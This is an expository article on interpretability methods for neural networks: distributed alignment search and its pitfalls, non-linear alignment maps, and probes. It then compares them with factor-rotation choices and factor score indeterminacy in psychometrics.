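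The choice of objective also matters inside the network. Training with a squared error aimed at the full effect overshot whole-state patching almost as much as training with cross-entropy did. With the same loss aimed at each location's own whole-state effect, the result was close to whole-state patching. This is partly true by construction, since training to match a target will match it where possible. But because the learned effect followed whichever target the researchers set, its size is poor evidence about the network. Overshooting can also occur without training. Summed over locations, the average difference between two classes of states gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect and the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

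### Published scores and a reporting check

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks that Arora and colleagues published in 2024, ranks methods by the size of their effect on the log odds. DAS ranks first, with a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 tasks. After they fixed this, DAS still beat whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at the five model sizes they re-ran. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

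They also rebuilt the benchmark's maps of where each effect occurs. Nearly all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching was excess at the same locations, rather than a sign that DAS had found better ones. This undermines the ranking more than the maps. The rebuilt map still supported the path that Arora and colleagues had inferred for words such as "ever", which need "no" or a similar word earlier in the sentence.

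Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, including its added effect when patched with one other region.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and do not count it as stronger evidence.
3. If whole-state patching has no detectable effect, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

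They also recommend repeating the swap with attention fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per test pair, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

The check measures only the size of a direction's effect, so it cannot show whether the direction is the right one. It would flag the hidden-state direction in GPT-2, even though that direction has the best independent support of any in this dispute, and it would pass the diagonal in the toy network, because the diagonal's effect exactly equals that of the whole state. Whole-state patching also shows only the net effect, so it cannot distinguish an unused location from one whose contributions cancel, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge.

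It also suits only experiments like theirs, where the right answer after a swap is always the source's answer. But in the earlier question about months, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. If the state holds both the month and the number, patching all of it gives April, so whole-state patching is no longer a sensible reference. Many of the most interesting uses of DAS are likewise attempts to change one variable and leave another alone.

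### States that the network never produces

A swap combines parts of two states, and the result may be a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that among convex shapes, a swap always stays inside only if the shape is a box aligned with the axes. Rotating the axes, as DAS does, guarantees this only if the states form a box aligned with the new axes.

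In measurements on language models, Boundless DAS, reconstruction with sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between two groups of states also all produced states further from natural states than natural states are from each other. Producing unnatural states does not by itself invalidate the results. In the toy network, the first and third numbers are always equal in natural states, so even swapping the supposedly faithful third neuron produces an unnatural state.

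A departure that has no effect later in the network doesn't undermine a claim about the network's overall behaviour, but it may undermine a more detailed claim. For example, a departure that cancels out when the next layer sums its inputs can still change the individual terms of that sum, which would invalidate a conclusion about single neurons.

The harmful departures activate parts of the network that natural inputs do not. The paper builds a network with three ReLU neurons that answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or the second neuron, never the third. Adding the average difference between A and B states to one of the B states activates only the third neuron. The network then gives the right answer, "A", but this doesn't show how it recognises A in natural inputs.

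Moving the altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states removes the effect, and the paper takes this as confirming that the effect came from the departure. But the correction also cancels the change for the other B state, which had activated the first neuron just as a natural A input can. The nearest point lies halfway between two natural A states, and the network does not classify that point as A either.

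Some departures cause no visible problem until the context changes. In an extension of the same network, the altered state gives the answer "A" when a context value is below 0.75, but between 0.75 and 1 it gives a third answer, "C", which no natural state gives at those values. A high IIA on one set of prompts therefore does not rule out such a hidden change, and no one can test every context.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by choosing subspaces whose activations depend on each other as little as possible, without optimising the effect of a swap. If two parts vary independently, ordinary inputs can produce any combination of their values. The parts in Makelov and colleagues' example depend heavily on each other, so this method would not select them. It would not select the toy network's third neuron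 either, because that neuron always equals the first.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a remedy that keeps the swap but adds a penalty to its training. After each swap, the hypothesised algorithm specifies what value every variable should have. The method averages natural states that have those values and penalises the distance between this average and the swapped state. In the Boundless DAS experiment on prices, a small penalty brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

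A test on artificial data suggests that the penalty helps the alignment map generalize to new classes. A small network sorted points into ten classes, and the researchers trained the map on some of the classes and tested it on the others. Training with the penalty alone gave a higher IIA on the new classes than ordinary DAS training did. Across runs, the distance from natural states during training accounted for 73% of the variance in that IIA. However, these were simple networks with known variables, and the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones. Staying close to natural states makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out, because even a small departure in the wrong direction can activate one.

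## What happens when the search is allowed more than rotations?

A rotation preserves every distance and angle between hidden states. The subspace it finds may still mislead a researcher about how the network works, but the arrangement of the states comes from the network. A more flexible alignment map can move states individually, so the arrangement may come from the map instead. Much of the value of a high IIA as evidence therefore comes from restricting the map to rotations.

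Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by running the search with three kinds of alignment map. The simplest leaves the state unchanged, and a greedy search assigns individual neurons to each variable. The second is the ordinary rotation. The most flexible is a reversible neural network, which splits the state into two halves and alternately adds to each half a non-linear function of the other. Subtracting the same functions in reverse order undoes the additions, so the map is invertible however complicated the functions are. More or wider layers make the network more powerful.

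### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

Sutter and colleagues prove that some invertible map aligns any algorithm perfectly with any network, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The inputs form a list, possibly an endless one, as all finite texts do.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that makes the network give it.
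4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with one number per variable and at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second one, if we ignore rounding.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. Suppose a layer's hidden state consists of two numbers, and the map sends the state for input 1 to (1, 1), the state for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate alone identifies the input. Replacing the first coordinate of base input 2 with that of source input 3 gives (3, 2), which no ordinary input produces. This pair identifies both the source and the base, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap. The map can therefore translate (3, 2) back into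 any hidden state for which the network gives that answer. Condition 3 guarantees one such state. Small changes to that state leave the answer the same, so there are infinitely many such states and the map never has to use one twice.

With 1,000 inputs, the table has 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. The researcher's algorithm supplies all of them. The network only has to be able to give each answer when put into the right state, and the same construction works for a rival algorithm. Condition 5 is needed because swapping a state with itself changes nothing, so in that case the network's own answer has to be right.

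Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A search limited to rotations may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but an unlimited search always succeeds, and they know of no principle for choosing a limit between the two.

### What flexible maps find in practice

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiments. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, both for the two equalities together and for the left equality alone. When a ten-layer reversible network replaced the rotation, IIA stayed nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using rotations would conclude that the two equalities are easiest to find early in the network, a difference that disappears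 with the more flexible map.

Even the flexible map scored only about 50% for the identity of the first object. When trained on 1,000 pairs, it scored above 99% on those pairs, but when trained on 1.28 million, it did not exceed 55% on them. It could apparently memorise a small training set but not a large one. In the third layer, the closest two states with the same equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest two with different values, compared with about 2 times for the raw inputs. The network had almost discarded the objects' identities. This helps to explain the map's low score, because a map of limited size struggles to separate such close states.

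On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for both equalities, far above chance.

The results for language models are more striking. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the same kind of name task that Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small. The variable was whether the giver is the first or second person named, and they swapped half of the mapped coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet the reversible network aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. Alignment was less accurate for the fully trained versions of the two smaller models, possibly because late training had made their hidden states harder to tell apart.

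The largest model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy but was sometimes higher, so the rotations may also have learned part of the task themselves.

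### Replies to the theorem

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In the experiments above, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. The trained model still had perfect alignment with the non-linear map and fairly high alignment with a rotation. This may be because a random network gives each name an arbitrary state, so the map can memorize the states for the training names but can't interpret those for new names. They ran this test on only one model, but it separates a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't, which ordinary held-out sentences failed to do.

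Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, two founders of the causal abstraction framework behind DAS, have replied by asking what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept the theorem and are willing to say that the network implements every such algorithm, because the map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is explanatory. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

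For example, suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, they should also be able to do it with up and down arrows in place of faces. A network's algorithm should carry over in the same way, which requires that the researcher has found variables the network actually uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict whether a model will perform well on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. They see this as a partial justification for linear maps and expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

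This position is reasonable, but it makes IIA on familiar inputs very weak evidence once the map is flexible. The lookup table gives perfect control only over pairs whose answers the researcher has already entered, so it can't be used to predict anything about the network.

### A small step beyond rotations

Problems begin well before the map becomes arbitrary. In *Parasite Features*, several of the same researchers tried to make a subject's gender control the number of a verb, so that "the man next to the counter" would continue with "is" and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". English has no such rule, so a competent model should not contain it. In Pythia-1B, one-dimensional rotations had some effect, and adding an invertible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates made it much stronger. The swap uses gender information from one direction to push the state along another that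 affects the verb.

Suppose gender varies along one direction and the verb depends on a perpendicular one. A perpendicular swap of any dimension can turn a difference of 1 along the gender direction into a shift of at most ½ along the verb direction. An oblique swap has no such limit, because it can measure the gender coordinate plus a tenth of the verb coordinate, then move the state ten units along the verb direction for each unit measured. Rotations can still create a false connection if the states differ enough along the gender direction or the output is sensitive enough to the verb direction. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the diagonal passes because the output weight of 2 makes up for the factor of ½. *Parasite Features* proves that false connections can pass with rotations, but under stricter conditions than with general linear maps.

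Nobody would propose the gender rule, so it is harmless, but the same thing happened with a plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right. Successfully swapping the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did poorly at finding the carry, but the slightly more flexible map did much better.

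The researchers then moved hidden states around the learned plane in layer 20 and recorded the answers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two corresponding directions were not perpendicular. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, the failure of rotations here may have been a correct rejection rather than a missed non-linear variable.

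### Rotations can fail

If rotations could fit anything, a passing rotation would be as uninformative as a passing reversible network. The chance-level scores for the identity of the first object already count against this, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* provides a more extreme case with its search for the carry. It tested Olmo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning and again after later reinforcement learning, and the learned subspace filled about half of the hidden state both times. In each pair of problems, changing the carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. The search had 1,024 training pairs and covered four layers and two positions in the text. These are the results on 64 held-out pairs:

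| Measure | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact predicted answer (IIA) | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The swap worked on one pair in one model and eight pairs in the other, even though a subspace with half the state's dimensions has more than four million free parameters. The test was strict because the whole answer had to be right, whereas guessing scores 50% on the equality task.

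The search may have failed because it looked in the wrong place, optimised badly, assumed a carry that the model doesn't use, or missed a non-linear code, but the study doesn't establish which. In both versions, linear classifiers could predict the carry entering a column from the state at the last token of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. But pushing the state along the classifiers' directions made the changed answer no more likely than pushing it along random ones. A reversible network might well succeed on the same pairs, but given the results on untrained Pythia models, that alone wouldn't show why the search failed.

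### The older argument about probes

Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are classifiers, linear or not, trained on hidden states. If no two inputs share a hidden state, the state identifies the input, so a powerful enough probe can compute any variable that the input determines. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe computes rather than what the network has computed. A very simple probe avoids this, but it may miss variables that the network encodes in more complicated ways.

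Sutter and colleagues show that interventions have the same problem, even though they test whether changing a state changes behaviour, because their results depend on the choice of alignment map. The problem is arguably worse than with probes, since a probe only reads the hidden state, while an alignment map also writes to it. A powerful map can both compute the variable and select the state that produces the desired answer.

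The probing debate produced several partial remedies. Some researchers measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, while others plotted its accuracy against its complexity or penalised complexity directly. None became a generally accepted standard for how powerful a probe should be. Researchers have applied the memorisation check to DAS, and comparisons with untrained networks serve a similar purpose.

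### Is linearity an assumption or a finding?

When a rotation passes a test on new inputs, it shows that the variable is linearly accessible at that location, because the test could have failed. But concluding that a variable doesn't exist because no rotation can find it is an assumption. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Most searches have allowed only linear maps, however, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence do use a non-linear code, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the position.

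Sutter and colleagues also cite language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These shapes rule out a single direction per variable, but not DAS, since a multidimensional subspace can contain the whole circle or helix.

For the Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because rotations work better when the model is better at the task, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. In the test with new names, both kinds of map succeeded on the trained model, so that test doesn't provide a formal argument either. Their success is good evidence that training taught the model something general about the order of the names. But the non-linear map scored higher than the rotation, which could be because the model encodes part of the variable non-linearly or because the map did some of the computation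 itself.

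## How do factor analysts choose between rotations that fit equally well?

Psychologists faced this kind of choice long before anyone searched for variables in neural networks. Factor analysis explains people's scores on many tests by a few unobserved quantities, called factors. In its standard form, any rotation of the factors explains the scores equally well, but analysts still pick one and give its axes names such as "verbal ability" or "anxiety". Many statisticians considered this choice arbitrary, and a proof that one popular method for choosing a rotation can recover the true factors appeared only a few years ago.

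### The factor model

For one person, the model is

x = Λξ + ε.

Here x lists the person's scores on p tests, and ξ lists their values on m factors, with m smaller than p. The matrix Λ contains the factor loadings, which are the weights that link each test to each factor. The vector ε contains the part of each score that is specific to that test. All scores and factors have mean 0 and variance 1.

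Researchers observe only x, so they estimate the loadings Λ from the correlations between tests. The model implies that these correlations equal ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ, where Φ contains the correlations between factors and Ψ contains the variances of the test-specific parts (Peeters, 2026, *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*). If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ is the identity matrix and the expression reduces to ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

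Suppose four tests depend on two uncorrelated factors, verbal and numerical ability. The last two columns show the loadings after a 45-degree rotation.

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The original loadings imply a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between vocabulary and reading. The rotated ones imply 0.57 × 0.42 + 0.57 × 0.42, which is also 0.48. Vocabulary and arithmetic have a correlation of 0 either way. But a psychologist would describe the rotated factors differently, as general ability and a leaning towards numbers over words.

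The same happens with any orthogonal matrix T, because (ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. Each person's factor values change from ξ to Tᵀξ to compensate. The choice of axes inside a DAS subspace cancels out of a swap in the same way. Moran and Aragam (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that if the factors follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the rotated factors do too. Both versions then give any set of scores the same likelihood, so testing more people doesn't help choose between them.

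### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Leon Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors in the 1930s, proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the fewest non-zero loadings for each test. He called this simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints his five rules. For example, every test should have at least one zero loading, and only a few tests should load on both factors in any pair.

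Thurstone also recommended plotting the loadings on each pair of factors. Under simple structure, most points lie along two streaks from the origin, and a good rotation lines the axes up with the streaks. If the points were spread evenly inside a circle, he would be "unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". He rotated the axes by hand. He could not prove that a simple structure was unique and could say only that his rules were probably sufficient. He recalled that the idea of simple structure met "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

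Henry Kaiser's varimax, published in 1958, turned the search into a calculation. Varimax looks for the rotation that maximises

V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ λᵢⱼ² )² ],

where λᵢⱼ is the loading of test i on factor j. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column, which is large when some loadings are big and the rest are close to zero. In the example, V is 0.145 for the original axes and 0.010 after the rotation, so varimax chooses verbal and numerical ability. Forty-five degrees is in fact the worst possible angle. At 90 degrees V returns to 0.145, because the same two factors have swapped places and one has changed sign. Cape (2024), in *On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction*, notes that a varimax solution is never unique beyond such changes of order and sign.

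With two factors, V follows a single wave that repeats every 90 degrees, so all its peaks give the same solution, but with three or more it can have several different peaks. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (Gniazdowski, 2021) builds a rotation from a series of turns, each in the plane of two axes. A search that improves one pair of axes at a time can stop at a lower peak, so careful analysts repeat it from random starting points, much as DAS users do.

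### Different criteria, different factors

The first example was easy because the right answer had many zeros. In practice, ability tests tend to correlate positively. Suppose the correlation is 0.625 between vocabulary and reading, 0.625 between arithmetic and geometry, and 0.5 between every other pair. The three sets of loadings below all reproduce these correlations exactly.

| Tests | General, contrast | Verbal, numerical (uncorrelated) | Verbal, numerical (correlated 0.8) |
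|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, reading | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.71, 0.35 | 0.79, 0 |
| Arithmetic, geometry | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.35, 0.71 | 0, 0.79 |

The varimax criterion is higher for the second solution (0.070) than for the first (0). Quartimax, an older criterion that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings, is higher for the first (1.28) than for the second (1.06). Both criteria are standard, but an analyst using quartimax would report a general ability, while one using varimax would report two separate abilities from the same data.

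The third solution comes from an oblique rotation, which lets the factors correlate. The simplest form of oblimin multiplies each test's squared loadings on two factors together and minimises the sum of these products, which is zero for this solution. Promax starts from the varimax solution, raises the loadings to a power so that small ones shrink towards zero, and fits correlated factors to the result.

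Allowing the factors to correlate doubles the freedom in choosing axes. Any invertible m-by-m matrix can now replace T, provided the factor values change to match. Such a matrix has m² entries, and setting each factor's variance to 1 fixes m of them. Peeters therefore requires at least m² − m restrictions to make the solution unique, compared with m(m − 1)/2 for uncorrelated factors. For ten factors, these numbers are 90 and 45.

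Two restrictions are enough to fix the rotation of two factors, so an analyst can always give vocabulary a zero loading on one factor and arithmetic a zero loading on the other. The third solution has four zeros, and the analyst can't arrange the other two. They appear because reading depends on the factors in the same proportions as vocabulary, and geometry in the same proportions as arithmetic. This is a good argument that simple structure can reflect a real pattern in the data, but it doesn't show that the two groups of tests have separate causes, because the solution with a general factor describes the same pattern.

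Moran and Aragam describe other restrictions that make the loadings unique. One is to let the first test depend only on the first factor, the second test only on the first two, and so on, but this gives the first few tests a special status that may not be justified. Another is to assume that every factor has at least two "anchor" tests that depend on it alone. The factors may then correlate, as long as each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other. Under this assumption, the third solution is the right one.

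### Is the choice only a convention?

The standard objection to interpreting rotated factors rests on a 1956 result by the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin, who showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng quote Cosma Shalizi, who asks of the factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" They note that textbooks report this result but still recommend rotation, because the rotated factors are usually easier to interpret.

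They attribute this success to the fact that real factors are often not Gaussian. A theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860 implies that if several quantities are independent and their joint distribution looks the same from every angle, each must be Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian factors form a round cloud of points, which doesn't show where the axes were. If the factors are instead usually near zero but occasionally very large, they form a cross, because both are rarely large at once. The arms of the cross, which are Thurstone's streaks, lie along the axes.

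Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng apply the varimax formula to the factor values of people as well as to the loadings of tests. For uncorrelated factors with mean 0 and variance 1, the second term of the formula is the same for every rotation, so varimax simply maximises the average fourth power. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"*, calculate this average for a mixture of independent factors Zⱼ that all have kurtosis κ. If the squares of the weights aⱼ add up to 1, it is

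3 + (κ − 3) Σⱼ aⱼ⁴.

The sum of fourth powers is 1 when the mixture contains a single factor, and smaller for every other mixture.

| Distribution of the factors | Along one factor | Halfway between two |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, κ = 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian, κ = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evenly spread over a range, κ = 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

With heavy tails, the true factors have the highest varimax value. Rohe and Zeng prove that, with unlimited data, varimax returns these factors, apart from order and sign. With Gaussian factors, every rotation has the same value, which is Anderson and Rubin's result again. With light tails, as the last row shows, varimax does worse than a random guess because it selects an equal mixture of the two factors.

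Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. Thurstone was therefore unknowingly checking a condition under which the rotation is identifiable when he checked for zeros. In a dataset recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 New York Times articles, the eight leading components formed clear streaks at odd angles to the axes, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

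This answers the claim that rotation can never recover anything real, but it doesn't justify every use of varimax. The proof assumes that the factors are independent, which psychologists often have good reason to doubt. It also requires enough people, and Han and Zhang show that the number of people must grow roughly with the square of the number of factors, k. If it grows more slowly, varimax almost certainly fails as the problem gets larger, even with heavy tails.

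The failure is a form of overfitting. With 100 factors, a typical person's list of factor values has a length of about 10. An axis that points straight at this person gives them a score of about 10, whose fourth power is about 10,000. In a sample of a few thousand people, one such score is enough to raise the average fourth power above that of the true axis. The sample size that guarantees success also grows as the kurtosis approaches 3, in some cases quadrupling each time the excess over 3 halves.

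Independent component analysis uses the same fact to separate mixed signals, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. It assumes x = Bz, where z contains the independent sources and B mixes them. Moran and Aragam state the central result, that if the sources are non-Gaussian, the data determine B apart from the order and scale of the sources. The sources can have heavy or light tails, because a method can look for any departure from a Gaussian. One source can even be Gaussian, since the others leave only one possible direction for it. But if two sources are Gaussian, the data no longer determine B, because the two form a round cloud in their own plane and can be rotated there without changing the fit.

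### Eysenck's and Gray's axes of personality

Sometimes two rotations correspond to rival theories of what causes the scores. Hans Eysenck described personality by two main axes, extraversion and neuroticism. He believed that introverts have more easily aroused brains and therefore learn associations faster. Jeffrey Gray kept the same plane but rotated the axes. One of his axes, anxiety, lies between neuroticism and introversion and reflects sensitivity to signals of punishment. The other, impulsivity, lies between neuroticism and extraversion and reflects sensitivity to signals of reward. In Gray's theory, extraversion is just the balance between the two sensitivities and neuroticism is their joint strength, much like the contrast and the general ability in the test example.

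Zinbarg and Revelle (1989), in *Personality and Conditioning*, say that questionnaire data cannot be used to choose between Eysenck's and Gray's theories, since all four traits lie in one plane. But the theories make different predictions about learning. Both predict that introverts learn better from signals of punishment. For signals of reward, Eysenck's theory predicts that introverts learn better, while Gray's predicts that extraverts do.

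Zinbarg and Revelle tested this in four experiments with 310 students in total. The students learned by trial and error which letters called for a button press, winning or losing points based on their responses. The table gives results from the first experiment. Each number is the trend in presses for letters that called for one minus the trend for letters that did not, so higher numbers mean faster learning.

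| | Low anxiety | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Low impulsivity | 1.05 | 1.93 |
| High impulsivity | 1.45 | 0.64 |

Anxiety helped the less impulsive students and hindered the more impulsive ones. This interaction was statistically significant in two of the four experiments, where it explained differences that extraversion and neuroticism did not. Neither of those traits had a comparably consistent effect. The evidence is modest, because the impulsivity scale had only nine questions and its reliability was between 0.46 and 0.68.

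The results favoured Gray's axes but did not support all his claims about them. On his account, anxiety should have affected only responses to the letters that called for holding back, yet among the less impulsive students it also improved responses to the others. A 45-degree rotation also looked wrong, because it would place anxiety equally far from neuroticism and extraversion. Anxiety had correlations of 0.73 to 0.88 with neuroticism and much weaker ones with extraversion. Zinbarg and Revelle concluded that impulsivity lies outside the plane. *The relationship between Gray's and Eysenck's personality spaces* likewise found that impulsivity was related to psychoticism, a third dimension in Eysenck's system, and might not be perpendicular to anxiety.

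Gray's main evidence came from animals. Pickering and Corr (2008), in *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, explain that drugs that relieve anxiety in people also change how animals respond to signals of punishment and to the absence of an expected reward, but largely leave responses to reward unchanged. Defining anxiety as whatever these drugs change could be circular. Newer drugs that act on the brain differently had the same effects on behaviour, which makes this less of a worry.

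The impulsivity axis had much weaker support. According to Pickering and Corr, Gray placed it at right angles to anxiety on an old diagram of temperaments and named it after a nearby label. "Optimistic" would have fitted the geometry equally well. Later research linked the reward system to dopamine, and dopamine to extraversion. Pickering and Corr at first thought this evidence too thin, but by 2008 they leaned towards extraversion as the reward trait. The outside evidence therefore supported Gray's anxiety axis but moved the other axis back towards Eysenck's extraversion, a combination that neither original rotation allowed for.

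*Personality neuroscience and psychopathology* (McNaughton, 2020) also questions whether factors should be perpendicular. It argues that separate brain systems can interact and so produce correlated behaviour, which is a reason to prefer promax to varimax. Pickering and Corr describe simulations in which three systems had independent sensitivities, yet the average output of the reward system depended on all three. Independent causes therefore need not appear as perpendicular factors in a questionnaire. McNaughton proposes starting with the biology, for instance with what a particular drug changes, and using that to set the axes.

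### From test scores to hidden states

Factor rotation moves axes within an agreed subspace. DAS has the same freedom, which is harmless, but two DAS runs can also find different subspaces. Varimax would simplify the axes within each subspace without resolving that difference. The difference more closely resembles the later stage of the personality dispute, when impulsivity turned out to lie outside the shared plane. Peeters warns that even after the axes are fixed, each person's values on the factors remain partly undetermined.

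The great advantage of DAS is that it lets researchers intervene. Psychologists cannot copy one student's anxiety into another, and drugs were the nearest substitute. But a drug's effect did not depend on where Gray wanted to put the axis, whereas DAS adjusts its direction until the swap gives the predicted answer, so even the diagonal in the three-neuron network can pass. A test that played no part in the search is a closer counterpart to the drug evidence. Examples include a new task or a comparison with a direction calculated without DAS, which Makelov and colleagues made for GPT-2.

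## Once the axes are chosen, is the factor itself determined?

A psychologist who has chosen a rotation knows how strongly each test depends on each factor, but still can't determine how much of a factor any one person has. This second problem is called factor score indeterminacy, and testing more people doesn't solve it.

### More unknowns than measurements

With p tests and m factors, the model describes each person by m factor values and p test-specific parts. Each person therefore has m + p unknowns but only p test scores.

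Take two tests that each have a loading of 0.6 on a single factor. (Two tests can't reveal their own loadings, so suppose that somebody supplies them.) Ann scores one standard deviation above the mean on both tests, and Ben scores exactly the mean on both. Here are two ways to fill in the unknowns, with the same specific part for each test:

| | Ann: factor | Ann: specific part | Ben: factor | Ben: specific part |
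|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 1.57 | 0.06 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| Second solution | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.41 |

In every case, 0.6 times the factor plus the specific part equals the observed score, up to rounding. But Ann's factor value is far higher than Ben's in the first solution and lower than his in the second.

Both solutions can be extended to a whole population without breaking any assumption of the model. The extension starts from the best linear estimate of the factor, f̂, the weighted sum of test scores that correlates most strongly with it. Here f̂ is 0.44 times the sum of the two scores, so it is 0.88 for Ann and 0 for Ben. The weights can be calculated from the loadings and the correlations between tests, without observing the factor.

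The estimate can't be the factor itself. If ρ is the correlation between the two, f̂ has a variance of only ρ², while the factor has a variance of 1. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, proves that no weighted sum of the tests can be the factor. A factor and p specific parts that are all uncorrelated need p + 1 dimensions, and the tests span only p. Any valid factor therefore has the form

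f = f̂ + u,

where u has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with every test.

### Guttman's bound

Now reverse the sign of u. The factor model restricts only variances and correlations, and u affects these only through its own variance and its zero correlation with the tests. Neither depends on the sign, so f* = f̂ − u is as good a factor as f. The correlation between them is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

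This is the lowest correlation two valid factors can have, because no two leftover parts can be more opposed than u and −u. Louis Guttman published the result in 1955.

For p tests that all have the loading λ, ρ² = pλ²/(1 + (p − 1)λ²). A loading of 0.6 gives these values:

| Tests | ρ² | ρ | Lowest correlation between two valid factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
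| 16 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

When an estimate correlates at 0.73 with its target, two versions of that target can still be nearly uncorrelated with each other. Below about 0.71, the lower bound on the correlation between versions is negative. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) sets a minimum of 50% shared variance between estimate and factor and calls 80% or 90% more reasonable. These levels correspond to lower bounds of 0, 0.6 and 0.8.

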